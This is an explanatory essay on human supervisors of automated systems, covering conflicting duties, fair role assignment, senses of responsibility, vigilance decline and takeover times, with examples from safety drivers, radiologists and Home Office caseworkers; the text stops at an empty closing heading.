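# Human supervisors of automated systems: conflicting duties, excessive expectations, and how to test whether a role is fair to assign

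## What does a supervisor of an automated system have to do?

A supervisor of an automated system watches a machine or program do a job, corrects its mistakes and takes control when it fails. Supervisors have worked on flight decks and in chemical plants for decades, and now also work in hospitals, government offices and test cars. The assigner is the organisation or official that creates the role and decides its duties, tools, hours and authority. Some assigners are legally required to create one. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems because technical safeguards cannot remove every risk, as Gaube, Langer and colleagues explain in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026). Engineers and psychologists have asked for more than forty years whether people can do what these roles demand, and philosophers and lawyers have asked who should be held responsible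 when supervisors fail.

### Three roles at different speeds

A safety driver sits at the wheel of a self-driving car under test. The software steers and brakes, and the driver may have only a second or two to override it when it misses something. The driver is also a passenger, and hard braking has injured test drivers at the robotaxi companies Waymo and Zoox (Mogg, 2026, *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*).

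A radiologist looking for bleeding in a CT scan of the head works more slowly. The decision is urgent, but the radiologist can look at the images more than once. In an example from Gaube and colleagues, software highlights suspect regions of the scan and gives a probability of haemorrhage. The radiologist reviews the flags, reads the images and decides.

An immigration caseworker at the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, works through a backlog rather than responding to emergencies. A tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) recommends which action to consider next in a person's case, and the caseworker accepts or rejects the recommendation. The campaign group Privacy International (2025) has complained that this human review may sometimes be too cursory to count, so that the tool in effect decides. The Home Office replies that IPIC only recommends and that it encourages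 staff to reject unsuitable recommendations. It also told the ICO, the UK's data-protection regulator, that it sets no targets for accepting or rejecting them. However, Privacy International found in documents disclosed by the Home Office that officials must explain a rejection but need not explain an acceptance. Both accounts can be true, because an office can set no targets and still make rejecting a recommendation more work than accepting it.

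### Monitoring, intervening and answering

Monitoring means looking for signs that the system is going wrong. Gaube and colleagues treat it as a problem of signal detection, in which the supervisor has to pick out evidence of trouble from mostly normal behaviour. The relevant information has to reach the supervisor in time, and the supervisor has to notice it and interpret it correctly. Monitoring can fail at the first step, however attentive the supervisor is. Since April 2026, all Home Office asylum caseworkers have had a tool that summarises asylum interviews, and a caseworker who reads only the summary cannot notice a fact that it leaves out. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (2026) reports that the ministry had to remove 9% of the summaries from its pilot because they were inaccurate or incomplete, and that its experts checked only 0.3% of those generated between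 April and July.

Intervening means changing what happens next, by braking, rewriting the report or rejecting the recommendation. The most demanding form is takeover, in which control passes from the system to the supervisor. Gaube and colleagues ask whether the supervisor is able to act, which takes permission, skill, willingness and a correct grasp of the situation, and whether any useful action is available with tolerable drawbacks. The safety driver has complete authority to brake but hardly any time to do so. The caseworker has more time and must explain each rejection in writing.

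Answering for a result means explaining it afterwards and bearing the consequences if the explanation is not good enough. Doctors have this duty, although the definition of oversight in *Keeping an Eye on AI* covers only monitoring and intervening. "The buck generally stops with the treating clinician", according to *Ethics of AI in Medicine*, unless the technology had a fault that the doctor could not have foreseen or discovered. Most of the AI experts and most of the health professionals interviewed for *Bridging perspectives* also placed final responsibility with the professional. A psychiatrist quoted in *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* expected to be liable for following a harmful recommendation "because I am the clinician of record", but could not say who would be liable if the recommendation itself was wrong. These interviews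 are evidence of what supervisors expect, but a court might decide differently.

Monitoring a system requires displays and time, and intervening requires working controls and permission to use them. Whoever assigns the role can make a supervisor fully answerable for the outcome just by putting a name on a form, while providing little of what monitoring and intervening require. Gaube and colleagues warn of this arrangement, in which people have "the responsibility, but not the agency, to prevent harm".

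### Why anything is left to supervise

Few designers set out to create a job like this. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, gave the classic account of how it happens in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper about process plants and, to a lesser extent, flight decks. Bainbridge observed that designers may regard the human operator as unreliable and inefficient and try to remove the operator from the system. They cannot automate everything, so the operator keeps the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The result can be "an arbitrary collection of tasks", with little thought given to supporting the person who does them. The operator mostly monitors the automatic system, and must take over or call someone more experienced when it goes wrong.

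Taking over from an automated system requires skills that the operator has few chances to use while the automation is running. A practised operator brings a plant to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and makes the process oscillate around the target. Skills and knowledge both fade without use, so a once-skilled operator may become inexperienced again after a long period of monitoring. The operator also needs to know the current state of the process. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants might come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before taking over to get a feel for this. A supervisor who must take over suddenly doesn't have that time. The need to take over also usually arises when something has already gone wrong and calls for unusual actions, so the operator ought to be more skilled and less busy than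 average at that point.

Monitoring is difficult partly because attention soon fades when little happens on a display. Bainbridge thought it a more serious problem that the organisation installed the automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, and now asks the operator to check its work. If a computer decides faster than a person can, and takes more factors into account, nobody can verify in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable, a task Bainbridge called impossible. If human judgement was not good enough to make the decisions, it is hard to see what standard of acceptability the operator is meant to apply.

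That conclusion holds best where the person and the machine judge the same thing from the same data. It is weaker where the person knows something the machine does not, as a radiologist may know from talking to a patient. It is weaker still where the errors are large and obvious. A safety driver does not need to drive better than the software to see that the car is heading for a pedestrian. The difficulty is watching for long enough and reacting soon enough. The ironies therefore affect the three roles to different degrees, and Bainbridge, who reasons from other people's studies, does not measure how large the effects are in any of the roles.

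Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on simulators, although no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen. The most successful systems, which rarely need a person, may need the largest investment in training. Bainbridge argued that the response to failures that develop within seconds and without warning has to be automatic rather than left to the operator, and that nobody should build the process if no reliable automatic response exists and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. This rule is awkward for anyone who plans to rely on a safety driver, though road hazards often come with some warning.

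The same pattern has reached office work through AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little direction. The person using an agent is often also its supervisor, pursuing their own goal while approving the agent's actions one prompt after another. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, connect this double role with "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve, and argue that prolonged use of AI erodes the abilities that oversight needs. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) raises a similar worry about users who keep reviewing and approving but pay only superficial attention to the details. Mitchell and colleagues are defending a position, and they describe some of their evidence as early. Still, the mechanism is the one Bainbridge described, and it would be surprising if it were limited to factories.

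### Four senses of "responsible"

When a supervised system causes harm, people say that the supervisor was "responsible", a word with several meanings. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished them with a story about a drunken sea captain, which Karin Boxer quotes and analyses in a chapter of Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility*. As captain, he was responsible for his passengers' safety. He got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship. Doctors considered him responsible for his actions, meaning that he was sane. A criminal court found him responsible for negligence, and he was also morally responsible for the resulting deaths.

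Hart's own list had four entries: role, causal, liability and capacity responsibility, with liability divided into legal and moral. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, take mental capacity for granted and work with these four senses:

- Role responsibility consists of the tasks and duties attached to a position.
- Causal responsibility means having been a cause of the outcome, though not necessarily the only or the most important one.
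- Legal responsibility is liability to punishment, or to paying compensation, under the law.
- Moral responsibility requires that the person caused the outcome, could in practice have chosen otherwise, and could reasonably have foreseen what would follow. To deserve blame, the person must also have fallen short of a moral duty or an expected standard of care.

Nearly all the senses of responsibility apply to the captain, so his case doesn't separate them well. Suppose instead that a hospital technician installs an update to the scan software and skips the required test. A fault in the update files a patient's clean scan from last month under today's date and sends the same old scan to the AI tool. The tool reports no bleeding, the radiologist looks at the images and agrees, and the patient goes home and suffers a stroke. Checking the scan was the radiologist's role, and signing the report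 was one cause of the harm, as was the faulty update. But nothing on the screen could have revealed the mistake, so the radiologist is not morally to blame, though the technician probably is. The hospital may have to pay compensation for its employee's negligence even if its managers did nothing wrong, because vicarious responsibility does not require a causal contribution, as *What's my role?* (2024) notes.

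Causal responsibility for an accident requires that the person was a cause of it, and moral responsibility requires that the person could have acted otherwise. Role responsibility has no such condition, which matters for supervisors. Porter and colleagues offer only criteria for judging whether a duty is appropriate to assign. It should be clear, suit its context, be achievable with the person's abilities and the support available, and not conflict with the person's other duties. Their example of an unachievable duty is an instantaneous takeover of an autonomous vehicle. The legal scholar Peter Cane, in *Role Responsibility* (2016), argues that responsibility in public institutions rests on authority and power, not on physical or mental capacity. If that is right, an official can hold a duty that he or she is in no position to perform, even though it should not have been assigned.

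### Fair to assign, fair to blame

Whether it is fair to give a person the role of supervisor is a question about the assigner's conduct. The assigner can answer it before anything has happened, by considering what the role demands of whoever will hold it. Whether it is fair to blame a supervisor when something goes wrong is a separate question, and the answer depends on what that person did, knew and could have done at the time.

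Whether a role is fair to assign does not settle whether the supervisor is to blame for an error. The radiologist with the mislabelled scan may have had a reasonable job, with enough time, good tools and the authority to overrule the software, and still deserves no blame, because even in a well-designed role a careful person will miss some errors. An employer who puts a safety driver alone in a car for ten hours at a stretch, longer than anyone could stay alert, has assigned an unfair role. But if the driver starts watching a film five minutes into the first shift and the car hits someone, the driver is still to blame, because the fatigue that would come later does not excuse watching a film at the start. The employer is also to blame, for relying on a safeguard it should have known would fail.

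An unfair role excuses its holder only for the failures it brings about. *Artificial intelligence in health care* sets out the standard conditions for moral responsibility, which are control over the action and sufficient understanding of it. A badly designed role can deprive a supervisor of either, but supervisors are not excused if they lost control through their own recklessness or were ignorant through their own negligence. So whether the role excuses the supervisor depends on whether the role's defects or the supervisor's own conduct produced the failure. Often both contribute. Porter and colleagues say that the safety driver in Uber's fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, had been negligent, and that she alone carried criminal liability despite well-documented engineering failures.

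*Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making* recommends that clinicians and developers agree on how to share responsibility before anyone uses a system, because otherwise clinicians are likely to bear an unfair share. Such an agreement makes unfair blame less likely, but the work may still be impossible for at least two reasons. Role conflict occurs when meeting one demand of a role, or of two roles held by the same person, makes it harder or impossible to meet another. For example, a caseworker may be told to clear cases quickly and to scrutinise each one closely. Role overload occurs when the duties are compatible but together need more time, attention or skill than the person has, as when a caseworker's only duty is scrutiny but more cases arrive than one person can scrutinise in a working day.

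Either problem can arise in a permanent job or in a stop-gap role, which an assigner creates because the automation cannot yet do part of the job and expects to end once it can. Safety drivers are the clearest example. In November 2026, Uber and the self-driving technology company Nuro announced tests of their robotaxi on public roads in the San Francisco Bay Area with nobody in the driver's seat (GeekRadar, *Uber’s Lucid robotaxi starts testing with the driver’s seat empty*, 2026). The companies' employees will be the first to ride without a driver, and the public is due to follow in early 2027.

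## When do a supervisor's duties conflict?

Robert Kahn and colleagues set out a theory of conflicting duties at work in *Organizational Stress* (1964). They define a role as what other people expect of whoever holds a position, and say that role conflict arises when the expectations of managers, colleagues and clients clash. *Role Conflict and Ambiguity in Complex Organizations* (Rizzo, House and Lirtzman, 1970) introduced a questionnaire to measure this conflict, and most later studies have used its questions.

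### Where the demands come from

Researchers usually sort role conflicts by their source. *Development of a Measure of Role Conflict* lists four kinds: intrasender, intersender, interrole and person-role conflict. A supervisor of an automated system can face any of them.

Intrasender conflict occurs when a single superior makes incompatible demands. Suppose the head of a radiology department wants every flagged scan reported within five minutes, and also wants the radiologist to write an independent reading before looking at the software's result. If a careful independent reading takes eight minutes, the radiologist cannot meet both demands.

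In intersender conflict, two people make incompatible demands. Engineers may tell a safety driver that braking early spoils their data on how the software handles awkward situations, while the safety manager tells the driver to brake at the first doubt.

Interrole conflict occurs when one person holds two positions with conflicting duties. For example, a doctor might check an AI tool's advice about patients while also leading the hospital's project to adopt the tool. Reporting the tool's errors protects patients but sets the project back.

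Person-role conflict is a clash between a job and the conscience of the person doing it. For example, an immigration caseworker may believe a recommended removal is cruel, even though the rules allow it and every manager agrees on what the caseworker should do. *Person/Role Conflict* (1981) observed that researchers had rarely studied this kind of role conflict separately from the others.

The four kinds are more useful for finding conflicts than for counting them. *Development of a Measure of Role Conflict* tested a questionnaire built around all four, and the answers fell into only three interpretable groups.

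*Person/Role Conflict* counts role overload as a kind of role conflict, while Newton and Keenan, in *Role stress reexamined*, treat it as a separate form of stress. Separating the two is practical because their remedies differ. A second radiologist would help a department with too many scans, but instructions to read each scan in five minutes and to read it carefully would conflict even if only one scan arrived all day.

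Role ambiguity is a separate problem, but it can produce overload. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked twelve people with grading experience to oversee an AI system that had marked student tests. They had twenty minutes for 82 answers, less than fifteen seconds each. They were told to check whether the system had awarded points correctly and to identify possible errors, but not whether to look at every answer. Most began by regrading everything, and later judged this inefficient. One participant knew that the job was oversight but said of the printed answers, "I reverted to old habits of grading exams". The task was manageable, but uncertainty about the job led participants to attempt more than they had time to do.

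Faas and colleagues also suspect some role conflict between the participants' wish to get every grade right and their role as overseers. When the participants designed a better interface, some left out the "accept" button for individual tests because it invited them to grade each one. The workshop had only twelve participants, so it cannot show how common the problem is, but they were experienced graders and still misread the role.

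### Measuring conflict

Rizzo's questionnaire has eight items about conflict and six about ambiguity, according to *Role Stress*, a summary by QIC-WD, an American centre for research on the child-welfare workforce. In the adapted version in McGraw Hill's *Self Exercise*, people rate each statement on a seven-point scale. One conflict item reads "I work with two or more groups who operate quite differently", and another is about doing things that one person is likely to accept and others are not. The safety driver caught between the engineers and the safety manager would score high on both. An ambiguity item reads "I know exactly what is expected of me", and agreeing with it lowers the score.

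Critics have objected that the ambiguity items tend to describe comfortable situations and the conflict items uncomfortable ones, so the two scales may partly separate positive statements from negative ones. *An Analysis of Role Conflict and Ambiguity Scales* tested 540 people in five samples and found that a wish to look good affected their answers about ambiguity but not about conflict. The Occupational Health Psychology Lab's *Role Stressor Scales*, written to fix problems in earlier measures, reverse the direction of half the items in each scale.

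Jackson and Schuler (1985), in *A Meta-analysis and Conceptual Critique of Research on Role Ambiguity*, defended Rizzo's scales as satisfactory. Their defence may still be right, but it was not independent, because it relied on two earlier evaluations that Schuler had co-written, one of them with House, who had helped design the scales.

The same article pooled the results of 96 others. The table gives some of its figures for role conflict. The corrected correlations allow for unreliable questionnaires and for samples with an unusually narrow range of scores.

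| Role conflict and... | Samples | People | Observed correlation | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tension or anxiety | 23 | 4,035 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| General job satisfaction | 37 | 6,314 | −0.31 | −0.48 |
| Inclination to leave | 13 | 1,915 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| Performance as rated by others | 14 | 3,119 | −0.07 | −0.11 |
| Objective performance | 3 | 769 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

People who report more conflict are more tense and less satisfied, but they perform about as well as others. This doesn't show that conflict is harmless apart from being unpleasant, because only three samples had objective measures, and the measures used in this literature include sales, profits and publications. A supervisor who copes with conflicting demands by skipping checks could do very well on a count of output until a check was needed.

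The evidence linking role conflict to strain is also somewhat weaker than it appears. Jackson and Schuler point out that one popular measure of tension includes questions about conflicting demands, so it partly measures role conflict itself. Nearly all the studies surveyed people only once, which makes it hard to tell cause from effect. Three studies that surveyed people twice did support the view that role conflict leads to dissatisfaction.

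A better job description may not resolve a conflict between duties, because it can clearly require a person to do two incompatible things. Written rules and procedures were associated with much less ambiguity (a corrected correlation of −0.49) but with hardly any less conflict (−0.11, too weak to distinguish from zero).

The UK's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety, covers both unclear and conflicting duties in the "Role" part of its Management Standards for work-related stress. Under these standards, which are guidance rather than law, employers should make sure, as far as possible, that the demands they place on an employee are clear and compatible, and should give staff a way to raise concerns about uncertainty or conflict. The regulator's staff questionnaire is a weak test of compatibility. Its "Role" questions are all about clarity, and a question about hard-to-combine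 demands from different groups counts towards a separate workload score. An employer could therefore get an excellent "Role" score even if its employees' duties conflict.

### Safety in words, throughput in practice

Questionnaires record how conflict feels to the person in the role. Cook and Woods (1994), in *Operating at the Sharp End*, show how it arises in ordinary work. They study people at the "sharp end", such as anaesthetists and pilots, who deal directly with a hazard. Managers, regulators and equipment suppliers at the "blunt end" determine their resources and constraints. Supervisors are at the sharp end, and the people who assign their roles are at the blunt end.

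One of their cases took place on a weekend in a large hospital. Four anaesthetists were on duty, three of them still in training, and five urgent operations were waiting, four in the main building and one in another. The nurses in the main building could staff only two operating rooms at a time. A nurse insisted that the operation in the other building go first, because the staff there could not go home until it was over. Surgeons complained that their patients' cases were becoming more urgent as they waited. The hospital was also a trauma centre, so the team had to be ready to start a major emergency operation at less than ten minutes' notice.

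The anaesthetist in charge committed everyone to the waiting operations, including herself. No trauma patient arrived, and the team completed all five.

Her decision was reasonable in several ways. Nobody had warned of an incoming trauma case, most such cases came late in the evening, and clearing the queue early would free people for them. But the person in charge was also expected to back up the operations in progress and answer emergency calls from elsewhere in the building, which she could not do while giving an anaesthetic. Trauma that needed immediate surgery came in once or twice a week. If those cases were spread evenly, the chance of one arriving during the hour or so when all the operations overlapped was about 1%. People soon stop noticing a risk that so rarely goes wrong, and many at the hospital regarded the episode as typical.

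Cook and Woods argue that the goals an organisation announces may differ from those its staff learn to pursue. Hospitals want their anaesthetists to put patient safety first, but also to hold down costs, avoid lawsuits and stay on good terms with the surgeons. If an anaesthetist notices a hint of heart disease before an operation and orders more tests, the operation is late, the surgeon is angry and the tests will probably find nothing. Skipping the tests keeps the day's schedule intact. But if the patient then has a heart attack, investigators can easily conclude that the anaesthetist should have followed up the hint, without mentioning the pressure not to.

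Supervisors can also learn from discipline and promotion which mistake to avoid. Cook and Woods mention the US Navy's contrasting treatment of two captains. The captain of the *Stark*, which failed to defend itself against an Iraqi missile attack in 1987, received a reprimand. The captain of the *Vincennes*, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people, later received a medal. An officer watching an air-defence display could conclude that failing to fire would harm a career more than firing by mistake, whatever the written rules of engagement required.

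Anyone who runs a hazardous system accepts some risk in return for what the system does, and "safety first" does not specify how much risk a supervisor should accept. Cook and Woods call it naive to expect people who work directly with such a system to choose safety every time: "The safest anesthetic is the one that is not conducted". A safety driver could likewise avoid every collision by never taking the car out.

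### Nine purposes for one person

Some conflicts begin earlier, when lawmakers or managers add a person to an automated process without deciding what the person is for. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, identify nine purposes that such a person may serve:

- Corrective: catching the system's errors, adjusting its output to individual circumstances, or countering its bias.
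- Resilience: acting as a backstop when the system fails, or stopping it in an emergency.
- Justificatory: giving reasons for decisions, so that people accept them as legitimate.
- Dignitary: sparing people the indignity of having a machine alone decide about them.
- Accountability: being there to hold liable, or to blame.
- Stand-in: showing that somebody has done something about the risks of automation.
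- Friction: slowing the system down.
- "Warm body": keeping a human being in a job.
- Interface: helping other people to use the system.

Many people serve several of these purposes at once, sometimes without difficulty. A doctor with the power, information, judgement and time to overrule software can both correct its errors and fairly be held responsible for the result.

Friction and resilience are harder to combine. Crootof and colleagues suggest that regulators could slow down high-frequency trading by requiring a person to approve each trade. Suppose the trading firm also expects this person to keep business moving whenever the software stalls. A long pause before a trade would then satisfy the regulator but count as a failure to the firm. Resilience can even conflict with itself, since a backstop may have to keep a failing system going or shut it down, which require opposite reflexes.

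Correcting errors conflicts with protecting jobs when human involvement makes the results worse. Crootof and colleagues note that saving doctors' jobs does not benefit patients if the doctors' involvement injures more of them. They add that people who want to keep their jobs often claim they are needed to catch errors. A supervisor in that position has a reason to find errors even when there are none. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) mention in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that people in badly designed oversight jobs might overwrite correct outputs to feel needed.

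Accountability can instead discourage supervisors from overriding a system. Sterz and colleagues suggest that supervisors who must file a report after each override may let a doubtful output stand if they expect to have no good explanation for changing it. The Home Office's rule on explaining rejections could have the same effect on its caseworkers.

Nobody can judge whether a supervisor is succeeding unless the purpose of the role has been stated. Michigan once used an automated system called MIDAS to accuse people of unemployment fraud. Crootof and colleagues recount that a later audit found 93% of its fully automated accusations were wrong, as were 44% of those a human reviewed. The human review was poor at correcting errors, even if it was an improvement, but it fully served the purpose of showing that a human was involved. Crootof and colleagues therefore recommend that whoever requires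 a human in the loop should state which purposes the person is meant to serve. Stating the purposes does not make them compatible, but it exposes a conflict before someone has to work with it.

### The recruiter who also checks for unfairness

Sterz and colleagues give an example of a job whose own duties can conflict. A human-resources manager uses an AI system to choose candidates for interview and must invite only the best. The manager must also oversee the system and reduce any unfairness in its recommendations. These duties conflict when the only way to correct an unfair shortlist is to invite additional candidates who appear less suitable.

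In a hypothetical case, the system ranks two hundred applicants and the manager invites the top ten. She notices that it marks people down for gaps in their employment, which affects more women than men. To correct this, she would have to invite three applicants ranked between fifteenth and thirtieth. That would lower the average score of the people she invites, which is how her own boss judges her.

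Sterz and colleagues say effective oversight requires four things: the power to make a difference, enough knowledge of the situation, control over one's own actions, and intentions that suit the role. The manager has the first three. She can change the list, she knows what is wrong with it, and nothing prevents her from acting. The conflict threatens her intentions, because as a recruiter she has a reason to leave the problem alone, which more training or a better display would not remove.

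The severity of the conflict depends on what is wrong with the ranking. If employment gaps don't predict how well people work, the system has underrated those three applicants. They may be among the best ten, in which case both duties require her to invite them. The conflict then comes entirely from her boss judging her by the faulty score, and judging her by how well the new employees turn out would remove most of it. However, Crootof and colleagues point out that a system's conclusions can be statistically accurate and still reflect a bias that society rejects. In that case, a fairer shortlist may have lower predicted performance, and somebody has to decide how large a reduction to accept, but it should not be a manager whose own evaluation suffers each time she corrects the ranking.

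### Three checks for conflict

An assigner can look for conflicts like these before anyone takes the job, by asking three questions about each pair of duties.

A supervisor's duties conflict when both may be needed at the same moment and one person cannot do both. The anaesthetist in charge faced this conflict, since an emergency call might come while she was in the operating room. Counting hours will not reveal the problem, because each duty may fit easily into the working day. A safety driver who must watch the road and also record what the software does may have only a few minutes of recording to do in a shift, but the car may fail to see a cyclist during those minutes. It is especially important to check for this conflict when merging two jobs, as Uber did when it gave one operator the work of two in its test cars.

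To find out whether rewarding one duty penalises the other, the assigner has to look at what the organisation measures, pays for and punishes. Its policies alone won't show this, since they nearly always demand both speed and care. Small burdens count as well, such as the explanation a caseworker has to write for each rejection.

Supervisors' duties can conflict when they audit their own decisions. The human-resources manager first accepts the system's shortlist as a recruiter and then reviews it for unfairness. If she finds a fault, she has to admit that she missed it the first time. Giving the review to a colleague removes that difficulty, but the colleague will know less about the vacancy, and the two may make conflicting demands on whoever runs the system. A small office may have no colleague to ask. An assigner who cannot separate the duties could at least have an outsider review a sample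 of the decisions.

### Ordinary trade-offs and unfair conflicts

Almost any job would fail at least one of these checks. Teachers have to cover the syllabus and help the pupils who fall behind, and nurses cannot be at two bedsides at once. Cook and Woods treat the ability to balance competing goals as part of expertise. If every role contains trade-offs, a conflict between duties cannot by itself make a role unfair to assign.

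Checks for conflicting duties only identify where the assigner has a decision to make. A trade-off is an ordinary part of the job if the assigner decides in advance which duty takes priority, tells the supervisor, and protects them if following that rule has bad results. The conflict becomes unfair when the assigner leaves the choice to the supervisor but canblame them for either decision. For example, a safety driver faces an ordinary trade-off if they may brake whenever in doubt and their manager defends the resulting loss of data to the engineers. The role is unfair if the engineers can complain about every unnecessary stop and the company can dismiss the driver after a collision.

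A rule is not enough unless the person who must apply it is protected from pressure to break it. The hospital already had a general rule that an anaesthetist must be available for trauma. On that weekend the surgeons and nurses pressed for the waiting operations to go ahead, and nobody defended the rule. The anaesthetist in charge had to weigh a patient who might never arrive against five who were already there. The hospital might have protected the anaesthetist by having a senior manager take the surgeons' complaints, or by requiring someone else to approve any use of the last reserve.

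Rules can also be too rigid. Cook and Woods describe a nuclear plant whose managers required operators to follow written procedures word for word, although the procedures were incomplete and sometimes contradictory. Operators could therefore be wrong whether they obeyed or not. This is a responsibility-authority double bind, in which people answer for outcomes they lack the authority to control. A priority rule should therefore specify which duty gives way and leave the supervisor some judgement about how. One such rule is "Keep one anaesthetist free unless the duty manager agrees otherwise". "Patient safety comes first" is too vague to settle which duty gives way.

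Conflicts of conscience need a different remedy. The caseworker who thinks a removal is cruel already knows which duty takes priority, and a clearer rule would only make the choice harder. The assigner can let the caseworker pass the case to a colleague without penalty. If there is no such option, the assigner should at least describe these cases to applicants before they accept the job.

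## Can a person keep watch and take over in time?

A supervisor whose duties never conflict may still be unable to perform them. A safety driver, for example, has to stay alert for hours while nothing goes wrong and then brake in time. Psychologists have measured how well people can do the two things this requires, which are sustaining attention and responding quickly.

### Watching for rare signals

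During the Second World War, radar observers on British aircraft searched for German submarines in the Bay of Biscay. They were well trained and had every reason to concentrate, yet they missed more submarines as a flight went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. He had people watch a pointer move around a clock-like dial in regular steps and report the occasional double step. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and more slowly over the rest of a two-hour watch, according to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*.

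Psychologists call this fall the vigilance decrement. In most later experiments it was complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it happened in the first 15. When the task was especially demanding, the fall began within the first few minutes. A two-hour limit on shifts would therefore do little to prevent it.

Performance that stays steady over time isn't necessarily good. In some experiments, people monitored between 6 and 36 sources of signals for several hours with little or no decline in performance, but they missed signals throughout.

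The best estimate of the decline comes from a 1995 analysis of 42 studies, discussed in *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025). Between the start and end of a watch, people's ability to tell signals from other events fell by an average of 0.71 on a scale that compares the change with the ordinary variation in scores. That is a substantial fall, but its size differed greatly between tasks, and researchers still disagree about what declines. People may become worse at distinguishing signals, or more reluctant to report a doubtful one, or their attention may lapse altogether. Some apparent losses of ability result from the way researchers calculate them, but Klein and Feltmate reject the view that all of them do.

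The disagreement matters because the two explanations call for different remedies. A safety driver who sees something odd but waits for more evidence might respond sooner if nobody complained about unnecessary braking. That tolerance would not help a driver whose mind has wandered, who needs a break.

Watching also takes more effort than it appears to. Grier et al. (2003) say vigilance tasks impose a substantial mental workload and are often highly stressful. They argue that people miss signals because they have run down their mental resources, not because they are drowsy. Other psychologists blame boredom or mind-wandering, and Klein and Feltmate doubt that a single explanation covers every case. But if watching is tiring, whoever assigns the role cannot treat a quiet shift as rest or measure a supervisor's workload by counting interventions.

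### Why reliable automation gets less attention

The National Academies report that people detect a smaller share of signals when signals are rare. One explanation is that observers start by overestimating how often a signal will appear, then report fewer signals as they learn the true rate. A safety driver whose software fails once a month will similarly learn that almost every suspicion is a false alarm, and this accurate expectation makes the one real failure harder to catch.

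Automation complacency is insufficient monitoring of an automated system, typically because the system seldom fails. In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh provided the first experimental evidence of its effect on performance. In four half-hour sessions, forty people did some flight-simulation tasks by hand while automation handled another. The automation's reliability stayed constant for some participants and varied for others. After about twenty minutes, participants with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting the automation's failures than those with varying reliability. When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently in both conditions.

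The participants were therefore able to catch the failures. They probably gave their attention to the tasks that needed it, which is sensible until the automation fails. However, the experiment compared constant with varying reliability, so it does not prove that people miss more failures as failures become rarer. The experiments on rare signals are more direct evidence of that.

In *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, the engineer Phil Koopman uses a hypothetical example to show how reliable automation can leave drivers less ready to intervene. If a car stops at only half of all stop signs, its driver will be ready to brake at every one. If it has stopped at 999 in a row, Koopman finds it hard to believe that any driver will be ready when it fails to stop at the thousandth. The Irish Times' *The very human problem with not-quite-self-driving cars* (2024) describes a similar failure on a test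 track. Volvo employees drove partly automated cars with alerts that kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Almost 30% still let the car drive straight into an object. They said afterwards that they had seen the object but trusted the car to deal with it until it was too late.

Better automation can be worthwhile even if it makes the supervisor complacent. Suppose a system fails 100 times a year and its supervisor catches 90 of the failures, so 10 get through. If an improved version fails 10 times a year and the supervisor, who now pays less attention, catches only half, 5 get through. But if the improved version fails 30 times and the supervisor catches half, 15 get through, more than before. Whoever assigns the role needs to estimate how often the system will fail and what share of the failures the supervisor will catch, and should also allow for the supervisor's skills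 fading as the system improves.

### How long a takeover takes

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies, nearly all done in driving simulators. The studies measured the time from a warning, or from the appearance of a hazard, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The 520 group averages for different conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds. The slowest group had little reason to hurry because it had a sixty-second countdown.

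Takeover time depends heavily on what drivers are doing beforehand. Holding a device such as a phone added an average of 1.33 seconds, and having closed eyes added 1.19 seconds, though few studies tested closed eyes. Martens and Zhang (2020) point out in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that some participants may have taken much longer than their group's average, and that collisions are outliers. Times also varied more in groups with longer averages (the correlation was 0.82), so conditions that slow drivers down also make them less predictable.

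A fast response is not necessarily a good one. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) count takeover time only up to the driver's first deliberate movement of the wheel or pedal. The driver then needs more time to steer around the hazard or stop. In the studies they reviewed that recommended a total time for the takeover, takeover time averaged 2.65 seconds and this extra time averaged 6.00 seconds. The recommended totals ranged from 5 to 15 seconds. Many experiments allow seven seconds, which some researchers consider too short for most drivers in real conditions. However, drivers who are warned much earlier may take the warning for a false alarm.

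Some real drivers are faster than the simulator studies suggest. Liang and colleagues calculated an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four car manufacturers. But even that would be too slow for the cars tested in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025). In situations that the automation could not handle, one car's takeover request came an average of 0.56 seconds before the car left its lane, and another's came 0.47 seconds before. Both times were shorter than the fastest group average in the 129 studies.

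A design that suits the average driver will not give many competent drivers enough time to take over. Takeover times typically have a long tail, with most drivers fairly quick and some much slower. Suppose they average 2.7 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.35 seconds, and follow a lognormal distribution, a common model for data with such a tail. Then 2.7 seconds would be too short for about 41% of drivers, 5.3 seconds would be too short for one in twenty, and 7.2 seconds would be too short for one in a hundred.

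The same driver may take over quickly on one occasion and slowly on another, so a late takeover does not necessarily mean the driver is bad. If each takeover had an independent 5% chance of being late, a driver would have a 64% chance of at least one late takeover in twenty. Dismissing each driver after the first late takeover would soon remove many good drivers without making the role any safer.

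### Time available and time required

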